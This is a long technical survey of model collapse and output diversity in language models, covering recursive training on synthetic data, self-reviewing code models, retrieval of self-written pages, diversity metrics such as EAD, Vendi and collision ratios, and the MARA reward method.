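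|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 50 units | Grows without limit |
| Latest batch only, but each batch larger than the last (n times the first) | 4.5 units | Grows without limit, slowly |
| All batches so far | 1.6 units | At most 1.64 units |

The approach in the middle row delays the problem but takes increasing effort. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) describes this compromise as a trade-off between deterioration and extra data and training. The approach in the last row does not require anyone to identify which data are real. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) stresses that each model trains on real and synthetic data "without any discrimination" between them. After 50 generations, the original real data make up 2% of the pool but still limit the error.

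A limited error can still be harmful. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) examines linear models trained on a mix of real data and synthetic data with systematically wrong labels. Adding data eventually stops helping because the error levels off at a floor that depends on the square of the synthetic share. If the quality of the synthetic data stays the same, cutting its share from 10% to 1% makes the floor about 100 times lower, but the floor disappears only if the share shrinks towards zero.

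These results are compatible because the papers define collapse differently. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts only an error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* counts an error that stops falling. Both theories are about prediction error in regression, so they provide little direct evidence about how many good poems or proofs a language model can still produce.

### Code models that review their own code

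Song and colleagues studied a loop that is becoming common in software, in which AI writes code, AI reviews it, and a later model trains on the result. They put four small code models through five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter chose 5,000 of those programs, and the model trained on them for 3,000 steps.

Some runs had no filter. Others used a fixed outside filter, which either checked that the code compiled or rejected short and repetitive programs. In the self-review runs, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the highest-scoring quarter. The score was based on either the probability it assigned to the code or how strongly it favoured the label "good" over "bad".

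The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each type of filter, it shows the version with the best final HumanEval+ score.

| Model | Before the loop | No filter | Outside filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
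| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model ended far below its starting point, whatever the filter. The paper concludes that stable training of this kind requires outside verification, but the scores do not show that the outside filters were better. Self-review scored highest on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no filter than with either filter in the table. Many of the gaps are small. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so SantaCoder's scores of 10.4% and 7.9% mean it solved about 17 and 13 of them.

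The outside filters were weak substitutes for a human reviewer, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. In a check of 500 programs after one round with the compile filter, 88% counted as valid, but only 12% ran without error. The other 76% stopped because a software library was missing.

None of the main conditions fine-tuned a model on human-written code in the same way, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of recursion from the effect of this kind of fine-tuning. Much of the damage also came early, with Qwen2.5-Coder falling from 37.2% to 12.2% on HumanEval+ after a single round with the compile filter. The study shows that these loops degraded the models, but it measures correctness rather than variety, so it cannot show that lost variety was the cause.

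### The self-confirming loop

Song and colleagues' theory is more convincing than their comparison of filters. In the theory, a reviewer accepts program c with probability r(c), so the accepted programs follow the model's distribution multiplied by r and rescaled. If r is higher for correct programs, each round moves probability towards them. But if the reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, r cancels out and the accepted programs have the same distribution as the unreviewed ones. The recorded scores may still be high, but review no longer affects what the next model learns.

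A model that reviews its own output could drift into this state. Training makes its programs more alike, and the same model then judges their style. The paper cites earlier evidence that language models tend to favour their own writing.

Song and colleagues report that this happened with the "good" or "bad" labels, where acceptance scores rose as correctness fell. The share of accepted programs cannot confirm this, because the filter kept exactly a quarter of them in every round. Correctness also did not fall steadily, since SantaCoder's HumanEval+ score under this filter rose from 6.1% in round four to 10.4% in round five. The theorem describes a real way for self-review to fail, but the experiment is only weak evidence that these models failed that way.

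An outside check can also become uninformative. Once a model writes only code that compiles, a compile test accepts every output. A check is useful for selection only if it still separates better outputs from worse ones among those the model produces.

AI review can also work well if it stays close to a sound outside standard, such as the judgment of a good human reviewer. Suppose the AI's probability of accepting a piece of code is always within 5 percentage points of the human's. If the human would accept half of the model's code, a bound in the paper implies that at most 10% of the training distribution differs from what human review would have produced. If the human would accept only a tenth, up to half could differ. The same reviewing error can therefore do more damage when the model writes mostly bad code.

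### Repeated rewriting by a fixed model

A model's output can be fed back to it as input without any training. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) took 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and news articles. They asked a model to rephrase each one, then to rephrase the result, and so on for 50 steps, showing it only the latest version each time.

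When the model always chose its most probable next token, the chains usually settled into one sentence or a short cycle. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B changed "begin" to "start" and back indefinitely. Once a sentence recurs, the chain must repeat, because the same input always produces the same output.

Random sampling, by contrast, gave varied output. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 steps, depending on the source. When the researchers extended the runs to 500 steps, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 steps, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer versions by then. Alternating between two models or two prompts also gave varied output, though some sentences came back.

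Recursion can therefore increase variety. A chain that starts from one sentence has no variety at first, and each random rewrite can add some. But Geng and colleagues counted even a one-word change as a new sentence, so their count does not show how many different meanings appeared.

Variety can also rise while responsiveness falls, as can happen with an entropy bonus. Each rewrite depends only on the version before it, so it cannot recover information about the original that an earlier rewrite lost (the data-processing inequality). Suppose there are four equally common starting sentences, and each step keeps the current sentence 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. After ten steps, the variety of outputs from a single starting sentence has risen from 0 to 1.77 bits. The variety of outputs pooled across all four starting sentences is still 2 bits, but the output's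 information about the starting sentence has fallen from 2 bits to 0.23.

When a model rewrites text, it can shift the text in a consistent direction as well as introduce random changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews a study in which nine models revised literary translations. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, but improved accuracy less consistently. They also made the text more like what the revising model would have written itself.

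### Retrieval of self-written documents

An assistant with a search tool can read pages that it helped to write. Druck and Smith, of the company Graphite, simulated this with 1,019 questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are. Each simulation began with web pages that a commercial AI system had cited. A model answered the question ten times from those pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles. These articles were added to the original pages or replaced them, and the model answered again.

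Druck and Smith counted the answers to a question about lists of products, people or places as collapsed when all ten named the same items. For other questions, the answers in every sampled pair had to be paraphrases of each other. By these definitions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, new articles joined a pool from which a search tool chose ten passages. Over 30 rounds of a test with 742 questions, the share of list questions with collapsed answers rose from 7% to 74%. A control without articles the model had written itself did not collapse.

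Chance resampling cannot explain how quickly the answers collapsed. In one version of the experiment, the model's articles replaced the original pages one at a time. After a single replacement, answers had collapsed on 22.8% of the list questions, up from 3%. Replacing every page at once raised the figure only to 28.7%.

One cause seems to be that the model relied unusually heavily on its own article. In that version, it cited 38.9% of its own articles, compared with 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% of those by people. Its own articles also scored higher on several measures of quality, but Druck and Smith still found a citation advantage of about 26 percentage points after adjusting for these scores.

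The results suggest that models favour their own answers or style, but the article may also fit the task unusually well because the model wrote it from an answer to that exact question. The original AI-generated pages didn't have this advantage, and the quality scores may not fully capture it. A better comparison would use an article that a different model wrote in the same way.

The model also exaggerated agreement among its sources. Answers generally mentioned an item more often than the sources did, and the effect levelled off once about five of the ten sources included it. An item in half the sources could therefore appear in nearly every answer and then in most of the new articles.

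Different streamers survived in each of nine simulations of the Twitch question. Even an item that appeared in all ten initial answers had a 7% to 10% chance of disappearing by the end, as *Half-Life* did in a simulation about the best video games.

The simulations do not show that deployed assistants have collapsed in this way, because they added no new human-written articles to the pool, and commercial systems may already filter or diversify their search results. But the detector classed 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as AI-generated, though it is unknown how many of them ChatGPT wrote.

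### Stable and hard to correct

A recursive loop that has collapsed can be very stable in the mathematical sense, meaning that it returns to the same state after a small disturbance. If every training example gives the same answer, the next model gives it too, and small changes in sampling make no difference.

This happens on a small scale within a single response, where each token becomes input for the next. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, had an aligned Llama chat model complete "Grace Hopper was". Its answers fell into four clusters. Mohammadi then cut one answer off early and changed "She was" to "She was not". The model continued with a few improbable tokens, then returned to its usual account of Hopper as a computer scientist and rear admiral.

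The aligned model returned to its attractor by falsely stating that Hopper was 114 years old when she died in 1992, although the prompt gave her birth year as 1906. Mohammadi reports that the base model had no comparable attractors, even at a low temperature. Mohammadi illustrates the return with one prompt, but it resembles janus's earlier experiments, in which text-davinci-002 returned to its original conclusion after edits to its answer.

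A loop is better described as unstable before it collapses than after. Before the collapse, a small detail, such as which article the program happened to add, can decide which answer survives. Afterward, the loop may hardly respond even to good reasons for changing its answer.

In the earlier example of two answers, the worse answer has a share of 0.67% after fifty rounds. Suppose a fact then changes and that answer becomes the better one by the same margin of 0.1. With unlimited samples, the two answers take another fifty rounds to reach equal shares. With 100 samples per round, there is about a 51% chance that the next round's samples contain no copy of the newly correct answer, in which case no later change in reward can bring it back.

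The main danger in a collapsed loop is therefore that the model cannot move away from a wrong or outdated answer. Continuing decline is a separate problem. The code models kept getting worse in several runs, but Song and colleagues did not measure whether the models' solutions had become more alike.

There is less evidence that alignment makes these loops worse, because none of these experiments put a base model and its aligned version through the same loop. Druck and Smith found that questions with more varied initial answers were less likely to collapse (the correlation between collapse and the number of different items named was −0.34). This fits the idea that a narrow model collapses sooner, but it may also reflect that some questions have fewer reasonable answers.

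### What fresh data and outside checks change

Fresh data can restore an answer that the model no longer produces. Xie and Hu write that researchers generally consider model collapse irreversible, which is true only while no outside data enters the loop. In a simple mathematical model from Zenil and colleagues, a share α of each new distribution comes from a fixed outside source and the rest from the current model, so each round removes a fraction α of the remaining difference between the model and the source. If α is 5%, the difference halves in about 14 rounds.

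A small share of fresh data can also prevent most of the loss from chance. Combining this formula with the one for random sampling gives the level where expected diversity settles if the model starts out matching the source. With 100 samples per round and 5% fresh data, diversity settles at about 91% of its original level. With 1% fresh data the figure is about 66%, and with none diversity falls to zero.

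The share may shrink over time, as long as it does not shrink too fast. If it is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model's initial error eventually disappears. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error never goes away.

In practice, a little fresh data may not be enough. Song and colleagues used fresh, verified code for 5% of the training programs, and after five rounds the language model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% without the fresh code. With 5% fresh data per round, the simple model would remove only 23% of an error in five rounds, so a large benefit was unlikely. The simple model does not explain why the result was worse, although this was a single small comparison.

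Keeping every earlier batch of data limits the build-up of errors because each new batch has less influence, but it also delays the effect of real changes. If a fact changes after 50 equal batches, and every later batch reflects the change, it takes another 50 batches before half of the pool reflects it. A loop that needs to stay current must give recent data more weight than simple accumulation does.

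An outside check provides a reason to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found that the strongest results came with the most reliable checks, such as formal proof checkers, and the weakest with a model's assessment of itself. The share of synthetic data can matter much less than the check. Zenil and colleagues note that a chess program can learn from games played entirely against itself because the rules still decide who won.

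A check on a model's outputs can select only from what the model produces. Suppose a check accepts right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine. If the right answer starts at 0.1% of outputs, it reaches about 87% in four rounds. If it starts at zero, it stays there, however good the check is. One batch with 1% fresh data containing the right answer would restart the process, and three more rounds would raise that answer to about 88%. If the model reviewed its own work and accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the restored answer would stay at about 1%, and a small later sample could lose it again.

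## How to tell healthy convergence from collapse

A loop that trains a model on its own output can select only among the answers the model still gives. Before starting one, a developer would want to know whether earlier training removed errors or good alternatives. Total diversity can fall in either case, so a drop doesn't show which was removed.

In Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints, the average embedding distance between answers to HumanEval programming problems fell by 72% from the base model to the final Think model. Accuracy rose from below 20% to 88%, so most of the programs that disappeared had been wrong. On short-story prompts the distance fell by 63%, but stories can't be automatically checked for correctness, so nobody can say how much of that loss was an improvement.

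Tracking accuracy alongside diversity helps only a little. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a case from Pandey's study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. The error rate barely changed, so removing errors cannot explain much of that fall. But diversity may have fallen because the agents' errors became more alike or their wording more uniform, and neither would mean that they had lost good alternatives.

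### What the diversity measures detect

The oldest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the simplest score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. Long texts tend to score lower because common words recur. The version that Karouzos and colleagues used, EAD, corrects for length by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random draws would produce:

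EAD = U / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T])

Here U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number, and V is the model's vocabulary size. They average the result over n-gram lengths of one to five tokens.

Counts of distinct words measure only how varied the wording is. "The train was late" and "The locomotive arrived behind schedule" contain eight distinct words out of nine, although they mean the same thing. That is a higher proportion than in "Approve the loan" and "Reject the loan", which are opposites but contain only four distinct words out of six. A model that paraphrases one idea can therefore score as more diverse than a model that gives contrary advice.

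Embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. The cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of texts.

Important differences between answers can be too small to show up in embedding distance. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think model's written reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 percentage points, yet embedding distance stayed at about 0.05. Two worked solutions that differ mainly in the final number have nearly the same embedding. The contradiction score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, but it has a weakness with longer texts: it compares the sentences of two answers by position, so reordering the points can change the score.

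Average pairwise similarity also hides how the answers are distributed. Suppose ten answers are all mild rewordings of one idea, and every pair has a similarity of 0.80. In another set of ten, eight answers share one idea and have a similarity of 0.86 with one another, while the other two each have a different idea and a similarity of 0.70 with every other answer. The average is again 0.80, but this set contains three ideas.

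The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of answers:

1. Put the similarity of every pair of K answers in a K-by-K table, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide the table by K and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_K, which sum to 1. They measure how the answers spread over independent directions.
3. Calculate exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

The score ranges from 1 for sixteen identical answers to 16 for sixteen completely unrelated ones, but intermediate scores can differ from the number of distinct ideas. If every pair among 16 answers has a similarity of 0.8, one eigenvalue is 0.8125 and the other fifteen are 0.0125, which gives a score of about 2.7. Sixteen rewordings of a single idea could produce that result, while two unrelated ideas, each repeated word for word eight times, would score only 2.

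To count the ideas in a set of answers, a person or a language model labels each answer by its content, such as the setting of a story or the thing to which a metaphor compares time. Researchers can then use the labels to calculate each idea's share of the answers, calculate the entropy across ideas, or list the ideas that are missing. Semantic entropy automates part of this by grouping answers that imply one another. The result depends on the labels, since counting "river" and "stream" as separate ideas makes a model look more varied. It also depends on sample size, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare ideas.

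Labels can also show *which* answers have disappeared, which the other measures cannot. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could lose whole viewpoints while keeping a wide statistical spread, or look collapsed while keeping the viewpoints that matter most. They also cite Tevet and Berant, who found that automatic measures of diversity perform worse than human judgement.

### Variety among correct answers

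When a program can check the answers, a tester can measure variety both among all the answers and among only the correct ones. Suppose each model answers the same problem 16 times. Before training, nine answers are correct and use five different methods, while the other seven are wrong in seven different ways. Two trained models each get 15 answers right.

| Model | Correct answers | Methods among them | Kinds of error | Kinds of answer in total |
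|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Trained model A | 15 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Trained model B | 15 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Total variety falls steeply in both trained models, which are equally accurate. But six of the seven kinds of answer A lost were errors, so its narrowing is mostly healthy. B lost the same six errors and also four of the five working methods. If a user can't follow B's remaining method, or needs a different one for a harder version of the problem, asking again won't help.

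The number of distinct methods can still overstate a model's diversity. If 12 of A's 15 correct answers use one method and the other three methods appear once each, two correct answers chosen at random share a method 63% of the time. If the four methods are spread as evenly as possible, the figure is 20%. More correct answers can also raise the count, and A has 15, compared with nine before training. In the lopsided case, a random nine of the 15 would contain only 2.8 methods on average, so a fair comparison uses equal numbers of correct answers.

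The split can also err in the opposite direction, by discarding a valid method. One of the seven wrong answers might have used a sixth good method and then made an arithmetic mistake.

Karouzos and colleagues applied the split to six tasks, using embedding distance instead of a count of methods. They asked how much of the fall in distance among all answers also appeared among the correct ones. The shares given in the paper's text are lower than those calculated by subtracting the average distances in its results table.

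| Task | Share of the fall that persists among correct answers, as stated | Share from subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.4% | 91–95% |
| Three mathematics sets | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | under 10% | about 10% |

The ranges from subtraction cover the final Think and Instruct models, except for HumanEval, where the figure is for Instruct. Averaging the split over individual problems or checkpoints could produce different shares, but the difference changes the conclusion for MBPP, where the stated 38% implies that most of the lost variety was error, while subtraction implies that most of it was narrowing among working programs. Under both calculations, narrowing among acceptable answers explains most of the fall on IFEval and little of it on HumanEval.

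The HumanEval result also needs caution because the second measurement counts a problem only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, and the base model seldom did. (The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another.) The base model's score may therefore come from a few easy problems, while the trained models' scores cover nearly all the problems.

Sentence embeddings were not designed to compare programs, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared the syntax trees of correct programs, measuring the share of parts that two programs did not have in common. The average was 0.53 for Think on HumanEval, and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. They took this as a sign that Think's solutions had become structurally alike, though the different benchmarks weaken the comparison.

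Variety among correct answers seems to have practical value. On a set of algebra problems, Think with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right on about 49% of first attempts, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as far apart as Think's. The RL-Zero model solved 79% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 68% for Think, and gained 15 percentage points from majority voting, against 7. It probably gained more from voting because its errors were also less alike. Varied methods cannot raise the score directly, because the vote counts only final answers.

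### When no program can mark the answers

Poems, plans and opinions need a different test of quality. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) covers work by Shypula and colleagues, who found that a fall in raw diversity need not mean less variety among high-quality answers. For example, a base model might write 16 different stories, only three of them readable, while its trained successor writes eight different stories, all readable. Total variety has halved, but the reader now has eight readable stories to choose from instead of three.

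This approach depends on a judge that can recognise good answers of different kinds. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic judges can do this. They took 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests and had 25 people rate each answer from 1 to 5. They also paired answers to the same request and had 25 people choose between them. Then they compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models prompted to act as judges.

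Reward models agreed with human raters clearly less when answers were similar in quality, and also when the raters disagreed with one another. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models don't score equally good answers equally. That would matter for training, because with a weak KL penalty even a small difference in reward can nearly eliminate one of two good answers.

Part of the drop is statistical, however. Suppose the true quality of a set of answers has a standard deviation of 0.6 and individual raters differ by about 1 point. An average over 25 raters then has an error of about 0.2, so even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only 0.95 with it. If the answers were so similar that their true quality varied by only 0.2, the correlation would fall to 0.71. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation, because it makes the human average less precise. The finding shows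 that automatic scores are a poor guide to close or contested cases, but it does not show how much of the drop is due to the judges.

A judge that favors conventional writing can hide collapse. If it gives every unusual poem a low score, a quality filter will remove those poems from the base model's output, and a trained model that never writes them will seem to have lost no diversity.

### How similar is too similar?

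For their main result, Jiang and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers to the same request were. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for testing. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, with a cutoff that excluded the least likely tokens. In the main comparison of 25 models, the average similarity among a model's answers to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

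The figure for the full list of more than 70 models was lower, at 70%. It ranged from 20% for a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters to 92% for Qwen-Max. The study did not measure the quality of these answers, so some of the small model's more varied answers may be poor.

Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues call the combined effect an "Artificial Hivemind" and warn that it could make human thought more uniform.

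The baseline was the similarity of answers to *different* requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. A score of 0.8 looks extreme beside it partly because almost any two relevant answers to the same request will share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary, whether people or models wrote them. Answers to different requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen, share none of this.

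In September 2026, critics published a reanalysis of answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They looked for pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To separate the ideas, they clustered the answers' embeddings for 50 requests and had a language model label the answers to 15 requests from the text alone.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
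|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled from the text) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustered embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. But Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8 even when they used a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is still two to three times the stricter baseline, the rate for pairs with different ideas. If these rates are comparable, at least 43% to 51% of the same-request pairs must have shared an idea, because pairs with different ideas could not have produced so many high scores.

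These figures may not be fully comparable. Jiang and colleagues' text describes the 61% as a share of pairs, while the caption of the accompanying chart refers to the average similarity for each request. The share of averages that cross a threshold can be quite different from the share of individual pairs that do. The stricter baseline also comes from models' answers, so it already includes any style that the models share when writing about one topic.

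Labels give a clearer picture of one famous example. Jiang and colleagues wrote that answers to "Write a metaphor about time" formed just two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. When the critics labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the study's models, a river appeared in 90% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers contained 144 different comparisons in all, but many came from a single model that answered with lists of ideas. Without that model, the total was 78.

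The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers still varied little. Two answers picked at random from that collection would both mention a river about 81% of the time. However, time was an unusually favourable topic for finding similar answers. It had the least variety within each model among the 12 topics that the critics tested on 15 newer models. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have collapsed onto the image or may reflect how often people use it.

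Only human answers to the same requests could show which explanation is right, and neither side has them. The critics tried to collect human answers to three requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The measure of sameness *between* models also lacks a reference point. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers to each request came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That number would be one if every model had a distinct style of answer, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is between these, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 varied human writers.

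Jiang and colleagues' revision of 6 October 2026 left the disputed points unchanged. The paper still describes the metaphors as two clusters and compares similarity with random pairs from different requests, and its human data are still ratings of models' answers rather than answers by people. It does acknowledge that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation. The critics' own results support the measurements, with an average similarity of 0.805 within their 15 models. It remains uncertain how much of that similarity is collapse.

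Other tasks do have human baselines. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after adjusting for differences in the structure of the answers. This comparison is better evidence of excess sameness than a high similarity score alone.

Even with a human baseline, whether people or models give more varied answers can depend on the task and the measure. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), human answers had the most evenly spread vocabulary in sentence completion, but one high-temperature setting of Gemini 2.5 exceeded them in a word-association task. On a different measure, the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same, people were only average in all the tasks.

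### Collapse relative to a target

More variety than the baseline is not necessarily better. A simulated electorate that splits evenly on every question is as wrong as one that always agrees. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* therefore defines collapse relative to a target distribution, using the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For answers with probabilities p_i, this collision probability is

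C = Σ p_i²

and the collision ratio is

R = C(model) / C(target)

An R above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the target does, which the paper calls mode collapse. An R below 1 means the model is too varied, or over-dispersed. In the earlier example of a survey on income inequality, 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people choose the four options, so two random respondents agree 37.5% of the time.

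| Model's shares for the same four options | C | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 0.375 | 1 | Matches the target |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 2.67 | Mode collapse |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0.67 | Too much variety |
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 55% | 0.375 | 1 | Right amount of variety, wrong opinions |

As the last row shows, a model can have exactly the right amount of variety and still give the least popular view as if it were the majority's. The ratio can't detect this, so a tester has to compare the two distributions option by option, for example with the KL divergence. The paper proves that the two collision probabilities differ by at most √KL(target ‖ model), measured in nats, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of at most 0.1. However, a small difference in collision probabilities does not imply a small divergence.

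For long answers that never match exactly, the same definition works with a similarity score between 0 and 1 in place of an exact match. The result then has the problems of measuring similarity, although using the same measure for the model and the target removes some of them.

The researchers applied the ratio to four small instruction-tuned models and three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a survey question. For three of the models, the median R was between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers had roughly a third to two thirds of the effective variety of real respondents' answers. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, had a median R close to 1.

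On programming problems, the same four models had median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Gemma models' programs were more alike than people's, while the two Qwen models' were less alike. But the human programs used as the target had passed the tests, and the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore come from errors, which measuring only correct programs would remove.

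Models can also agree with one another without matching people's judgments. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared how models and people from different cultures rated the expression of emotions on a scale from 1 to 6. The average correlation was 0.72 between two models but only 0.47 between models and people. A company that combined several models to imitate a varied population would get less disagreement than it needed.

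The right target depends on the task. A simulated survey should match the population, including opinions that the developer dislikes. A sum has one right answer, however many people get it wrong. A request for a random number from 1 to 100 should give each number an equal chance, even though people favour some numbers. For brainstorming, a developer may want a wider range of ideas than any group of people would provide. The choice of human comparison also matters, whether it is many people answering once each or one person answering many times, because one person giving 50 answers might repeat favourite ideas too.

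### Matching the test to the question

Even with a good target, measuring how much a model's outputs vary can mislead. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, some models almost always took the same side by default but argued the other side when asked. Judged by their defaults alone, they would have been classed as collapsed. In Wang and colleagues' agents, reasoning could vary from sample to sample without depending on the puzzle, a fault that high entropy concealed.

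Small samples often miss rare answers, so testing whether a model has lost alternatives takes many more samples than measuring the variety of its usual answers. The test should also track individual problems or ideas, because gains on some can offset losses on others in an average.

None of these tests has an agreed pass mark. Results are most informative when the tester uses the same prompts, sampling settings and number of answers before and after training, and also compares the answers with a target where one exists.

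| Question | Test | Healthy reading | Collapsed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do valid alternatives remain? | Mark or rate the answers, then compare variety among equal numbers of good ones with the earlier model and the target | Variety fell mainly because errors disappeared, and good answers are about as varied as the target | Good answers are also much more alike than before or than the target |
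| Can the model still reach them? | Take many samples, then check pass@k and the methods used for each problem | Solutions that the earlier model found still appear, even if some are rarer | Solutions have disappeared, even though accuracy on a single attempt rose |
| Can a user steer the model? | Ask for opposing viewpoints on the same question and check both answers | The default may be narrow, but the answer changes to fit each instruction | The answer stays the same whichever viewpoint the user requests |
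| Does the output depend on the input? | Try to match each text to the prompt that produced it (the retrieval test) | Matches are well above chance, even if answers to one prompt hardly vary | Matches are near chance, even if entropy is high |

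## Methods for keeping variety, and what they cost

The simplest way to keep variety is to train less, but Dierking and colleagues point out that this also gives up the improvements training was meant to bring. More selective methods try to keep good answers varied while removing bad ones. Some change the reward, some train the model towards a chosen mix of answers, and some leave the model unchanged and alter how users sample from or prompt it.

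### Rewards that stop favouring the leading answer

Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy favours good answers that have a slightly higher reward or that the reference model already found more likely. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which GX-Chen and colleagues propose, adjusts the rewards to cancel both advantages. The developer sets a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good. In each batch, the good answer that the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, while the reward of every good answer y becomes

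R̄(y) = R(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

A good answer therefore gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference model. Putting R̄ into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R̄(y)/β) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(z)/β) · π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β)

The answer's starting probability cancels, so all good answers end up equally likely, whatever the value of β. In the earlier example, two correct answers start at 30% and 2%, and a wrong one at 68%. With β at 0.1, the adjustment raises the rarer correct answer's reward from 1 to 1.27, and the two correct answers end up at almost exactly 50% each, rather than about 94% and 6%.

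The formula also has drawbacks. It ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so a poem that barely qualifies becomes as likely as the best one. It equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than ideas, so an idea with ten good wordings gets ten times the share of an idea with one.

GX-Chen and colleagues tried MARA on Qwen3-1.7B with prompts from real chatbot conversations. No program can grade answers to such prompts, so they set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards. They built this version of MARA on RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and compared it with both. They measured quality with a second reward model that was not used in training.

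| Model | Quality | Variety in wording (EAD) | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

Quality did not suffer, but the gain in variety was modest. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a clear gain. Embedding distance stayed below its starting level under every method. Results were similar in a drug-design test. In one task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules and the standard method found 6,569, but MARA's count of mutually dissimilar molecules was no higher (59 against 67).

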